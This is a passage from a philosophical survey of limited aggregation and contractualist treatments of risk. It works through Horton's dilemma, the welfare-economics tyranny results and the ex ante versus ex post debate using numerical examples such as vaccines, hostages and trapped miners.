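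We could extend it by comparing every claim with the strongest one on the waiting list. But suppose the strongest claim belongs to a dying patient who needs only a cheap treatment. That claim would make all mild impairments irrelevant, so after saving the patient, the hospital would have to spend the rest of its money on a few very expensive severe cases. It is hard to see why, since the patient will live either way.

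The hospital could instead spend its money in stages. Suppose that saving a life costs $500,000, treating a severe impairment $25,000 and treating a mild one $100. Suppose also that ten severe impairments outweigh one life, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one. The first $500,000 could save the life or treat twenty severe impairments, so the hospital treats the twenty. It then spends a second $500,000 in steps of $25,000. Each step could treat one more severe impairment or 250 mild ones, so the hospital treats 5,000 mild ones in total. But the second $500,000 could also have saved the life, and mild impairments were supposed never to outweigh a life.

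### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every version of limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, presents it with four harms: death, paraplegia, losing a limb and losing a finger. Each is as bad as two cases of the next. Losing a limb is relevant to a death, but losing a finger is not.

A hospital can help either ward A, where one patient is dying, or ward B, where a thousand patients will each lose a finger. It should choose ward A. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia arrive in ward A, and five facing the loss of a limb arrive in ward B. If we match claims starting with the most serious, the five lost limbs outweigh the death, which counts for only as much as four. That leaves a hundred paraplegias against a thousand lost fingers, which count for as much as 250 paraplegias. By this method, the hospital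 should switch to ward B, even though ward A gained more patients, with worse injuries. This result is the first horn of the dilemma, and Hart agrees that it is devastating for any rule that leads to it.

A rule can avoid this result by continuing to favour ward A, but then it runs into the second horn.

| Choice | Who should be helped |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 limbs | The 5 limbs |
| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 fingers | The 1,000 fingers |
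| 1 death and 100 paraplegias, or 5 limbs and 1,000 fingers | The death and the paraplegias |

The two groups that lose separately win when we combine them. This violates Weak Additivity, the principle that two groups which each beat a rival should together beat their combined rivals.

Hart shows that no version of limited aggregation can satisfy this principle. If we pair the same groups differently, the death wins against the thousand fingers, which are irrelevant to it, and the hundred paraplegias easily outweigh the five limbs. By Weak Additivity, the death and the paraplegias should then win the combined choice. But by the same principle, the pairs in the table imply that they should lose. Since every version has to violate Weak Additivity, there is no advantage in accepting the first horn as well.

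Hart thinks we can give up the principle. It fails for ordinary goods, since one bookend is worth more if you have the other, and a football team with better individual players can lose to one that plays well together. Claims also affect each other. A claim about a finger that would otherwise count against a claim about paraplegia loses its force when a death is also at stake.

Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side to explain the verdict in the combined case. The five limbs are closer to the paraplegias than to the death, so a few of the paraplegias cancel out the limbs. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, and the fingers don't count. Hart adds that this gives people better explanations, because it is easier to accept losing to someone with a similar injury than to someone with a much milder one.

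The rule still has results many people will find hard to accept. Suppose one person will die and five others will each lose a limb, and the rule tells us to help the five. Now add two lost limbs to the dying person's side and a billion lost fingers to the other. The two new limbs cancel two of the five, and the remaining three can't outweigh a death, so the billion fingers don't count and we should help the dying person's side. Yet the fingers would easily have outweighed the two limbs if we had compared them separately. Tomlin, discussing a similar case, calls this "moral alchemy". Hart can answer that he forbids a group to lose its lead only when what it gains is at least as good in every respect as what its rival gains, and better in some respect. Neither side's gains meet that condition here, since one side gained stronger claims and the other gained more of them.

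Horton also argued that accepting the second horn makes lives depend on trivial things. Suppose you can press one of two buttons on your left and one of two on your right. The left buttons save either the dying person or the five limbs. The right buttons either prevent the hundred paraplegias or save the thousand fingers. If your arms are slightly too short to reach both pairs at once, you face two separate choices and should save the limbs and then the fingers. If your arms are slightly longer, you face a single choice and may save the dying person and prevent the paraplegias.

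Hart replies that what matters is whether choosing from one pair limits what you can choose from the other, and that the length of your arms is irrelevant. In Horton's example, choosing from one pair doesn't limit the other, so you could save both the fingers and the dying person, and the two don't compete. In the combined wards, saving the fingers means letting the person die. This seems a good answer. If the dying person isn't saved in Horton's example, it is only because five other people keep their limbs.

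### Three islands in the fog

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) adds uncertainty. In its example, you have a ship and a supply of medicine. Without the medicine, one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. The example assumes that losing an arm is relevant to a death, and that losing a finger is relevant to losing an arm but not to a death. Because of thick fog, you know only that you are near one island and can reach one other with some delay. Your ship is equally likely to be in any of three positions.

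| Nearer island | Farther island | Where limited aggregation sends you |
|---|---|---|
| A (1 death) | B (1,000 arms) | B |
| B (1,000 arms) | C (1,000,000 fingers) | C |
| C (1,000,000 fingers) | A (1 death) | A |

Wherever you are, you should sail to the farther island. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of being on the nearer island and the same chance of being on the farther one. Their chances of rescue are therefore the same whichever you choose, and the longer trip adds a stressful delay, so it is worse for everybody.

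Kowalczyk concludes that a defender of limited aggregation has to reject one of three principles. Statewise Dominance says that if you should prefer one action however the facts turn out, you should prefer it before you know the facts. The Better-Prize Principle says that a given chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one. Ex-Ante Pareto says that you shouldn't choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects than another option would. Unlike earlier puzzles about risk, Kowalczyk's doesn't rely on the assumption that people should accept a small chance of disaster for a likely gain, because even someone who refused all risks would prefer to be rescued without delay.

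Kowalczyk sets aside the option of rejecting the Better-Prize Principle, which leaves two ways to revise limited aggregation. The ex ante version works out each person's expected harm and then adds up the expected harms that are relevant. It implies that you should go to the nearer island, even though you know you would regret that choice wherever you turned out to be. The ex post version adds up the actual harms that would be relevant in each possible situation and then averages the totals. It implies that you should go to the farther island, which all the islanders would vote against.

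The puzzle depends on the circular ranking in the table. Under full aggregation, the million fingers always rank first and the single death last, so the farther island isn't better in every position. The nearer island is the better choice, because the expected benefits are otherwise equal and nobody has to wait.

### What the axioms rule out

Welfare economists study the same conflict by listing axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable ranking of social outcomes should satisfy, and working out which are compatible. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, describe two dangers. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst-off person. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to the worst-off person justifies substantial sacrifices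 by any number of other people. Fleurbaey and Tungodden prove that any ranking that satisfies some standard axioms must allow at least one of these tyrannies. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2015), in *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences*, show that the dilemma is even more severe.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
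| Weak Pareto | An outcome in which everyone is better off is better |
| Pigou–Dalton transfer | Narrowing the gap between two people without changing their total never makes things worse |
| Replication invariance | The ranking stays the same if we replace each person with the same number of identical copies |
| Non-aggregation | A large gain to someone very badly off outweighs tiny losses to any number of well-off people |
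| Aggregation | Large gains to everyone else outweigh a tiny loss to one person |

No ranking can satisfy all six axioms. If we keep the first five, we must accept a form of maximin, the rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2023, revised January 2025) asks whether weaker versions of these principles are compatible. He replaces the last axiom with two alternatives. Under *quantitative aggregation*, a small loss to one person is acceptable if some fixed number of people each gain much more. *Ratio aggregation* instead requires a fixed proportion of the population to gain.

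Quantitative aggregation conflicts with non-aggregation even without replication invariance or the Pigou–Dalton axiom. For example, suppose there are six poor people and 6,600 rich people. Suppose also that a 20-point gain for a poor person justifies taking 1 point from every rich person, and that a 5-point gain for each of a hundred people justifies taking 2 points from any one person.

1. Help each poor person in turn. Each of them gains 20 points, and each rich person loses 6.
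2. Now take 2 points from one poor person to give 5 points to each of a hundred rich people. Do this eleven times to each poor person, choosing a different hundred rich people every time. Each poor person loses 22 points, and each rich person gains 5.

Every step seemed to be an improvement, or at least no worse. But by the end, each poor person has lost 2 points and each rich person has lost 1. If the ranking is transitive, it counts the final outcome as no worse than the starting point, which contradicts weak Pareto.

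Ratio aggregation does better. Sakamoto shows that it is compatible with non-aggregation, transitivity, the Pigou–Dalton axiom and a stronger form of the Pareto axiom, provided that we give up replication invariance. His example of such a ranking combines the total shortfall of everyone below a poverty line with the average well-being of the whole population:

Value = *w* × Σ (*uᵢ* − *p*), over everyone below the line, + (1 − *w*) × average of all *uᵢ*

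Here *uᵢ* is a person's well-being, *p* is the poverty line, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that *w* is 0.2 and that a town of a thousand people has one inhabitant below the line. Raising that person by 10 points, without lifting them over the line, adds about 2 to the value. If everyone else loses 1 point, their losses lower the value by about 0.8. Even in a town of a billion, the losses would lower it by no more than about 0.8, because the average can't drop by more than 1. But if the poor person loses 1 point and everyone else gains 10, the loss lowers the value by about 0.2 and the gains raise it by about 8. The ranking therefore avoids both tyrannies.

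The problem with giving up replication invariance appears when we join a thousand such towns into one country. When each poor person loses 1 point and everyone else gains 10, the thousand losses together reduce the value by about 200, while the rise in the average still adds only about 8. Each mayor could therefore be right to adopt a policy that the national government would be wrong to adopt for all the towns. Sakamoto lets *w* vary with the size of the population, but if *w* falls too low, tiny losses to the well-off again outweigh a large gain to the poor.

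His ranking also lets large gains to many people outweigh a terrible loss to one. In his example of a country he calls Omelas, the ranking places an outcome with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above an outcome with one person at 0 and everyone else at 100.

Fleurbaey and Tungodden suggested a different compromise, in which each person counts for less than the person ranked just below them. Sakamoto objects that in a large population, almost everyone would then count for almost nothing. If each person's weight is about 1% smaller than that of the person just below them, one version of this proposal ranks raising the worst-off person in a population of a million from 90 to 100 above raising 999,000 others from 100 to 300.

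These results don't apply to Voorhoeve's rule because how it ranks outcomes depends on the alternatives. Someone who wants a single transitive ranking has to give up replication invariance, accept a form of maximin, or let tiny losses add up without limit.

### The price of adding everything up

Full aggregation takes the last of these options and avoids all the problems above. Adding a claim to a group always strengthens it, two losing groups never become winners by joining together, and no sequence of approved choices leaves everyone worse off. But if a claim to avoid a headache has a strength of 0.001 and a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, we should let ten thousand people die to spare slightly more than a billion people a headache.

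Tomlin sees this as a considerable drawback. He still finds full aggregation more plausible than pairwise comparison, which would let a billion people become paralysed to save one life, and he thinks both views are at least internally consistent.

Norcross tries to make the conclusion about headaches easier to accept by comparing it with speed limits. We can reasonably think that raising a speed limit is sometimes better than keeping it, even though many drivers gain only convenience and a few more people die. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he reaches the same conclusion about headaches by considering small risks of death. The comparison with speed limits is not decisive, because drivers who save time on a faster road also share the danger, while headache sufferers take no risk when someone else dies for their relief. To accept full aggregation, we have to distrust our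 strong conviction that no number of headaches is worth a life and rely instead on principles like Weak Additivity, which few of us have thought about.

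## Should justification look at each person's risk or at the eventual victims?

Many policies, such as raising a speed limit, give everyone a small benefit and a small risk of death, and nobody can tell in advance who will die. Contractualists disagree about whether people's complaints against such policies should be based on the risk each person runs or on the death that somebody eventually suffers.

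Suppose a city of a million people can add a medicine to its water. The medicine will spare everyone a day's headache, but it will also give each resident an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. As before, let a claim against death have a strength of 100 and a claim against a headache a strength of 0.001. Discounted by its probability, each resident's claim against death has a strength of 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001, which is a tenth of the strength of their claim against the headache. If the city had only one resident, and we cared only about her, we should add the medicine.

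With a million residents, the chance that nobody dies is (999,999/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. The average number of deaths is one.

The ex ante view measures people's complaints by their prospects before the outcome is known. For each person, we multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. The medicine improves everyone's prospects, so on this view nobody can complain about it and the city should add it.

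The ex post view measures complaints by the harm the eventual victims suffer, whoever they turn out to be. Someone who dies from the medicine loses 100, and nobody loses more than 0.001 if the city does nothing. Even if we reduce the victim's complaint to 63 because there may be no victim, it is still tens of thousands of times stronger than anyone else's, so on this view the city should leave the water alone. Full aggregation gives the same answer as the ex ante view here, because a million headaches add up to a loss of 1,000, while the expected loss from death is 100.

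### Driving, flying and vaccines

Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998, and critics soon pointed out that it seems to forbid a great deal. Elizabeth Ashford gives the example of air travel, where parts occasionally fall off planes and injure people on the ground, including some who never fly. Each person's risk is tiny, but eventually someone will be terribly injured, which is worse for the victim than giving up flying would be for any one passenger. The same reasoning applies to driving and to large construction projects. Aaron James warned in 2012 that on the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*). James thinks we let ambulances break traffic rules, although they sometimes kill people, because each of us may one day need to reach a hospital quickly. This justification appeals only to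 each person's own prospects, so we don't have to count the lives that ambulances save.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) doubts that contractualists can deal with risk at all. Many of their principles seem to her like aggregation under another name, and she thinks the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct that carries some risk to others.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) gives the most developed answer to this worry, defending the ex ante view. An earlier version helped change Scanlon's mind, as Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. We can produce only one of three possible vaccines.

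| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who survive unharmed | None | About 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Children who survive with a paralysed leg | 1,000,000 | None | None |
| Children who die | None | About 1,000, and nobody knows which | 1,000, and we know their names |

Vaccine 2 gives every child the same 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed, independently of the others. Vaccine 3 never works for children with a certain genetic trait, and we already know who has it.

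Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better than both of the others, because some children die under each of those, and Vaccines 2 and 3 probably rank equally. Frick thinks that ranking them equally overlooks the special position of the children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help. With Vaccine 2 we know that someone will die but not who, whereas with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die".

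Frick defends Vaccine 2 by starting with a single child. Rüger illustrates the argument by assigning a value of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death. Vaccine 1 guarantees the child 8, while Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2. If we add a second child in the same position, we have the same reason to choose Vaccine 2 for him, and neither child's treatment takes anything from the other. The same is true as we add more children, up to a million. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

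This also explains how the view differs from utilitarianism. Vaccines 2 and 3 both save about 999,000 children, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them and ranks both above Vaccine 1. Frick rejects Vaccine 3 because a child it cannot help would lose a life worth 8, while no other child would lose more than 2 if we chose Vaccine 1 instead.

But the argument assumes that the gamble is good for every child, and people differ in how much risk they will accept. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding (2021) objects that contractualist approaches to risk neglect these differences, and that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds these approaches set. A cautious parent might well prefer the certainty of a limp to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing their child. Among a million families there would surely be many such parents, and we couldn't tell them that they had reason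 to prefer Vaccine 2.

Frick also questions why the ex post view treats one child so differently from a million. Suppose that Clara alone receives Vaccine 2 and dies. Frick thinks she has no complaint, since the gamble was a good one. If a million other children take the same gamble, her risk is no greater, but the ex post view gives her a decisive complaint because it was practically certain that someone would die. Frick regards this as a disguised way of adding up different people's losses across possible outcomes. Rüger replies that this kind of addition is harmless because one person really does die when many small risks add up to a likely death, whereas nobody suffers the sum of a million headaches.

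### Choices made in stages

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seems to allow policies that improve everyone's prospects beforehand but harm some people once carried out. Suppose we pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments lead to enough new treatments, the policy improves everyone's prospects, because each of us is far more likely to benefit from the research than to be one of its subjects.

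Frick replies with the decomposition test, which requires each voluntary act in a policy to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. The random draw passes. But by the time the doctors begin the experiments, they know who their subjects are, and these people face certain agony. The doctors cannot justify the experiments to them, so the policy fails. Vaccine 2 passes because after giving it to the children, we do nothing more to the unlucky ones.

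The decomposition test gives the right answer in this case, but only because somebody has to act after the draw. Suppose a machine picks the subjects and experiments on them without any further human decision. Switching it on is a single act that improves everyone's prospects, and most people would still think it monstrous. An ex ante contractualist can reply that people may reject a policy for reasons other than its effect on their prospects, such as that it stigmatizes them or threatens their autonomy. Endörfer explains that Rahul Kumar calls these reasons intrinsic considerations. This is a good reply to the machine case, but it means that the decomposition test doesn't explain why the experiments are wrong.

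### When nobody knows who will die

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau gave an influential argument for the ex post view in 1998. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia if you do. The explosion would be ten times as bad for the victim as pneumonia would be for you. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1% chance of a loss ten times as great as yours, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is clearly wrong, because we know that somebody will be badly hurt, and not knowing who is no reason to take the injury less seriously.

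Rüger tests the same idea on the vaccines. In his first case, a laboratory has identified the thousand children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help, but its computer breaks down before anyone reads the names. On Frick's view, it would be wrong to use the vaccine if we knew the names, but once they are lost we may use it, because each child again has a 99.9% chance of survival. Frick accepts something close to this, since he allows us to use such a vaccine if it would be very expensive to find out whom it will fail. Rüger cannot see how a computer fault could matter so much. In his second case, there are two such vaccines, which fail for different groups of a thousand unknown children. We pick one at random, and then the laboratory recovers the names of the children it will fail. Rüger asks whether we should now switch to the other vaccine, when that would only condemn a different thousand children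 whose names we don't know.

Rüger's main case involves a villain with 26 hostages in separate boxes. He will shoot either at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Those 25 have heavy glass that will deflect the bullets, but the hostages inside will be left slightly disfigured. If we don't choose between the two, he will kill everyone. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, the disfigured hostages would be at 9.5. If we can see that a woman, Zeta, is in the last box, contractualists agree that we must save her, since she would lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5.

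Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the last one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it.

- If he shoots at the other 25 boxes, each hostage can expect (10 + 25 × 9.5)/26, or about 9.52.
- If he shoots at the last box, each can expect (25 × 10)/26, or about 9.62.

On the ex ante view, we should therefore let him kill the person in the last box. With *n* other hostages, this holds whenever 0.5 × *n* is greater than 10, so whenever *n* is greater than 20. Full aggregation gives the same threshold. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view brings back the aggregation that contractualism was supposed to avoid, since the verdict depends on the number of hostages even though that number makes no difference to what any victim suffers.

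Frick describes his view as a way to count the numbers without aggregating. This is defensible, because each hostage considers only their own prospects, and the number matters because it affects their own chance of being in the last box. But the view's agreement with utilitarianism is still awkward. If one person among 200,000 will die unless all the others get a headache, contractualists say we must save that person. On the ex ante view, we no longer have to if nobody knows who it is, since the headaches have a combined strength of about 200 and the death only 100, so the protection that made contractualism attractive would depend on whether the victim can be identified.

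One could object that shooting at the last box isn't in everyone's interest, because it is terrible for whoever is inside. Rüger thinks Frick cannot say this without also giving up his view that we may use a vaccine that will fail a thousand children we can't identify in advance. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues more generally that the principle that we shouldn't choose a policy if another gives everyone better prospects is incomplete, because a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. If we pick out the hostages by name, they all have better prospects when the villain shoots at the last box. But if we pick one out as "the person in the last box", that person's prospects are far worse. If we count a policy as better for everyone only when it is better on every way of picking people out, the principle no longer tells us to sacrifice the hostage.

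### Deciding as if we knew

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it can even be irrational to follow people's prospects. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger called Teresa can give them both one of two medicines. One leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment and a well-being of 0.8. The other lets one child keep excellent sight, with a well-being of 1, and leaves the other child with a severe impairment and a well-being of 0.65. Each child has an even chance of keeping excellent sight.

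The risky medicine gives each child 0.825 on average, so it offers both of them better prospects. But Teresa cares about whoever ends up worst off, so if she knew which of Adam and Bill would be lucky, she would choose the safe medicine for the other's sake. Since she would choose it in either case, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say she should choose it now. The children's guardians might favour the gamble, but one of them does so only because he doesn't know what will happen to his child.

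This is a strong argument against basing the choice on shared ignorance, but it applies only where we would make the same choice in every possible case. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that it does not apply when only Adam is ill, because Teresa would then choose differently depending on whether he would be lucky. They also admit that the even chance might make the unequal outcome less unfair, and if this matters enough, Teresa may choose the gamble even with full information.

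Because of this limitation, the principle doesn't rule out adding the medicine to the city's water. There is a 37% chance that the medicine kills nobody, and if we knew it would kill nobody, we would certainly add it. Strictly speaking, the principle doesn't rule out Vaccine 2 either, because there is an extremely small chance that every child survives. It rules out only policies that are certain to have a victim, so its defenders need a further principle for cases where a victim is very likely but not certain.

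Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force on whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against screening. But screening would have helped the women who, without it, would die early of undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors shouldn't advise a patient to do something that is bad for her on average, but they argue that public officials also have to care about who ends up worst off. Officials might therefore have reason to move money from other services to make screening less burdensome, even if this slightly worsened each woman's overall prospects.

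### One trapped miner

So far the ex ante view has favoured a group that shares the same risk. It can also favour a single known person over a great many statistical victims, people who will be harmed but whom we cannot identify in advance. Frick imagines a miner trapped in a collapsed shaft. We can spend all our money on rescuing him or on making the mine safer for a hundred other miners, which would reduce each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average.

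Frick would rescue the trapped miner. His death is certain if we don't, while each of the others would lose only a two-percentage-point improvement in their chance of survival. Many people agree, but this comparison between individuals stays the same however many other miners there are. If there are a thousand, rescuing the one man leads to an average of twenty more deaths among them, and if there are a million, it leads to 20,000. Frick concedes that the view goes too far in such cases, and he would let considerations of overall well-being override it once the loss of life became great enough.

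John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a similar pattern in public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out a conflict between saving the greatest number and saving the people most at risk. John argues that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many of these cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

Rüger objects that defenders of any theory could make Frick's concession to excuse its unwelcome implications. If an ex ante contractualist may turn to overall well-being in such cases, so may an ex post contractualist, who could then use Vaccine 2 on the ground that a million paralysed legs are worse overall than a thousand deaths. The concession doesn't help with the hostages either, because overall well-being also favours shooting at the last box.

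According to Frick, the ex post view makes the opposite mistake and requires abandoning the trapped miner, because two deaths are worse than one. Rüger thinks Frick is treating an average as a certainty. The safety work has only about a 27% chance of saving exactly two people, and about a 60% chance of saving at least two. An ex post contractualist can take these odds into account and need not abandon the miner. This seems right, but it doesn't help when there are a thousand miners, because it is then practically certain that the safety work would save more than one.

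### Doomed victims and unlucky ones

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to keep the appeal of the ex ante view without letting ignorance alone determine what we may do. He builds on cases from Michael Otsuka, who defends the ex post view. To avert a disaster that would kill millions, we must either cause a Floridian called Bob Johnson to lose a leg or expose all forty million Californians to a small risk of death. In each version, as far as anyone can tell, every Californian has a one in forty million chance of dying.

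| The danger to California | Standard ex ante view | Steuwer's view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dust cloud will kill the one person with a certain genetic trait | Spare Bob | Spare the Californian | Spare the Californian |
| A random wheel in the sky will kill exactly one person | Spare Bob | Spare Bob | Spare the Californian |
| Forty million separate random guns each threaten one person | Spare Bob | Spare Bob | Spare the Californians |
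| A gas will either kill everyone or do nothing | Spare Bob | Spare Bob | Disputed |

Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in the dust and wheel cases. Steuwer agrees about the dust. We don't know the name of the Californian with the genetic trait, but that person already exists and is certain to die if we release the dust. Contractualism is about whether we *could* justify our action to each person, so it shouldn't matter whether we know who that person is. Steuwer would therefore also save the hostage in the last box, because someone is already sitting there.

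The wheel is different because, before it spins, nobody is certain to die. If we take Bob's leg instead of spinning the wheel, he can ask whose complaint outweighed his, and there is no answer, because there is no particular person the wheel would have killed. Steuwer says that the ex post view here justifies our action to a mixture of people from different possible futures, not to any one person.

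His fourth case raises a different problem for the ex post view. The gas has a one in forty million chance of killing all forty million Californians, so on average it kills one person, just as the wheel does. But even the worst-off Californian has only a tiny chance of dying from it. If we discount that person's complaint accordingly, the ex post view requires us to spare Bob, and it then treats the wheel and the gas differently despite their equal average death toll. If we instead add the forty million tiny complaints together, defenders of the view have to explain why we may not add up the disappointments of football viewers.

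Steuwer also shows that the ex post view can depend on which government makes the decision. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical can prevent this but gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. Over the whole state, there is a 63% chance that someone dies, so the ex post view forbids the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance is only slightly over 1%, which may be low enough for saving a finger to outweigh it. The view could therefore allow the chemical if each county or smaller district decides for itself, but forbid it if the state decides for all of them, even though each resident's benefit and risk are the same in both cases.

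Steuwer holds that someone who was doomed from the start has a stronger complaint than someone who had a real chance and was unlucky. He illustrates this with a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. At an air base in the Pacific, only one pilot in four survived their missions. Commanders could have doubled the survival rate by choosing half the pilots by lot and sending them out with more bombs and too little fuel to return, but they refused. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as bad if nobody knew which planes lacked fuel. The usual ex ante view would accept this second version because, as far as anyone knows, it reduces each pilot's risk of death from 75% to 50%. The ex post view would accept it because fewer pilots would die. The example is less convincing than Steuwer supposes, since pilots who expected to die might well ask for the plan, and another quarter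 of them would die without it.

Steuwer's view requires chances that exist in the world and not only in our heads. To meet the objection that the laws of physics leave no room for such chances, he counts an outcome as open if the facts about people and ordinary objects don't settle it. The outcome of a coin toss is open in this sense before the toss, but once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is settled and we just don't know it. He takes car accidents and falling aircraft parts to be open in the same way as a future toss, so his view permits driving and flying.

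Vaccines are a harder case. The victims of a rare fatal reaction are unlucky if it comes from a random mutation, but doomed if it comes from an inherited trait. Steuwer accepts that his view might allow a health authority to use the vaccine in the first case but not in the second, even if it killed the same number of people and nobody could identify them beforehand. He also accepts that we should still spare Bob's leg if the wheel were going to kill ten Californians instead of one. But he thinks the number of deaths could become so large that we should abandon the contractualist answer, much as most people think we may violate a right to prevent a catastrophe.

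### Complaining about the harm and the risk

Another compromise starts from the ex post view. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, observes that people can complain about a risk even after they have escaped harm. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's life and the gun doesn't fire, Smith still has a serious complaint. If it does fire, Smith can complain both that Jones killed him and that Jones put him in danger. Suikkanen would therefore look at people's lives after the event, count every harm at its full size, and add a complaint about the risks they lived under. The two complaints can be added together because both belong to the same person.

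With Vaccine 1, each child can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced a 100% risk of one. With Vaccine 2, an unlucky child can complain about dying and about having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Suikkanen says that if risks ground strong enough complaints, a child's two complaints about Vaccine 1 together outweigh the unlucky child's two complaints about Vaccine 2, and we should choose Vaccine 2.

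We can use Rüger's numbers to see how strong these complaints must be. Let a death count as a loss of 10 and a paralysed leg as a loss of 2. Let *k* be the weight of living under a risk, compared with suffering the average harm it involves.

Complaint about Vaccine 1 = 2 + *k* × 2

Complaint about Vaccine 2 = 10 + *k* × 0.01

The complaint about Vaccine 1 is stronger only if *k* is greater than about 4. Living under the risk then has to count for about four times as much as the average harm, although under Vaccine 1 the "risk" is just the certainty of an injury that we have already counted. In the case of the city's water, the complaint about withholding the medicine is 0.001 + *k* × 0.001 and the complaint about adding it is 100 + *k* × 0.0001, so the first is stronger only if *k* is more than about 111,000. With a weight that large, the harm that people actually suffer hardly counts, and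 the view is practically the ex ante view.

Suikkanen leaves the weight open. He argues that whatever the right answers are in such cases, some version of his theory will match them. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also means that we can't use the theory to decide whether to add the medicine, because we have to decide that before we can choose the weight.

Suikkanen argues that the trapped miner has a complaint about being abandoned as well as one about dying, because people rely on one another for help in an emergency. With a hundred other miners, this additional complaint is enough to justify rescuing him. With a million, a policy of always rescuing known victims would make life so dangerous for everybody else that their complaints about risk would outweigh his. Unlike Frick, Suikkanen reaches both conclusions without appealing to overall well-being.

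### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

If we may impose a risk on people, we still have to ask what we owe to the people it harms. Endörfer discusses Kumar's case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when a piece of a plane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury, so we can expect about ten injuries.

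Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. We could pay this sum to each person who is injured, or we could pay fifty cents in advance to everyone who lives under a flight path and nothing more to those who are injured. Either scheme costs about $5 million and is worth fifty cents on average to each person at risk. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view therefore gives nobody a reason to reject the advance payment, and that it would even favour a dollar in advance over the promise of $500,000 in the event of injury. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after his accident, that we had already paid him fifty cents.

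One might object that people would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that we could raise the advance payment, for example to $10,000, until they preferred the money. That would cost $100 billion, but he points out that contractualists can object only to what each contributor has to pay, not to the total. The argument doesn't need such a large payment, because an ordinarily cautious person facing a risk as small as Jeb's might accept a dollar or two instead of the insurance.

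He also considers the reply that we have a general duty to help people in serious need when we can do so with little sacrifice. If this duty gives Jeb only emergency treatment, we still leave him much worse off than we need to. If it gives him as much as full compensation would, he no longer has a serious complaint, so the ex post view can permit air travel too and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

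The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. Endörfer agrees that money cannot make up for a death, so the ex ante view would keep its advantage wherever a risky activity kills people. Frick's decomposition test also suggests an answer that Endörfer doesn't discuss. Refusing to help Jeb after the accident is a separate act, and we have to justify it to him at the time. By then his injury is certain, and each of the many people who fly would have to pay only a little to compensate him. An ex ante contractualist can therefore say that the flight was permissible but that leaving Jeb without help would not be.

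Endörfer's argument does more to make the ex post view acceptable. The view allows an activity if its victims can be fully compensated and no contributor can reasonably refuse to pay their share. It still forbids aiming a loaded gun at someone's legs and paying for the damage, because people may reject such treatment whatever they receive afterwards. It can also allow speeding ambulances that run over one person for every two they save. The person killed has as strong a complaint against allowing the ambulances as each person saved would have against banning them, so the second life saved can break the tie.

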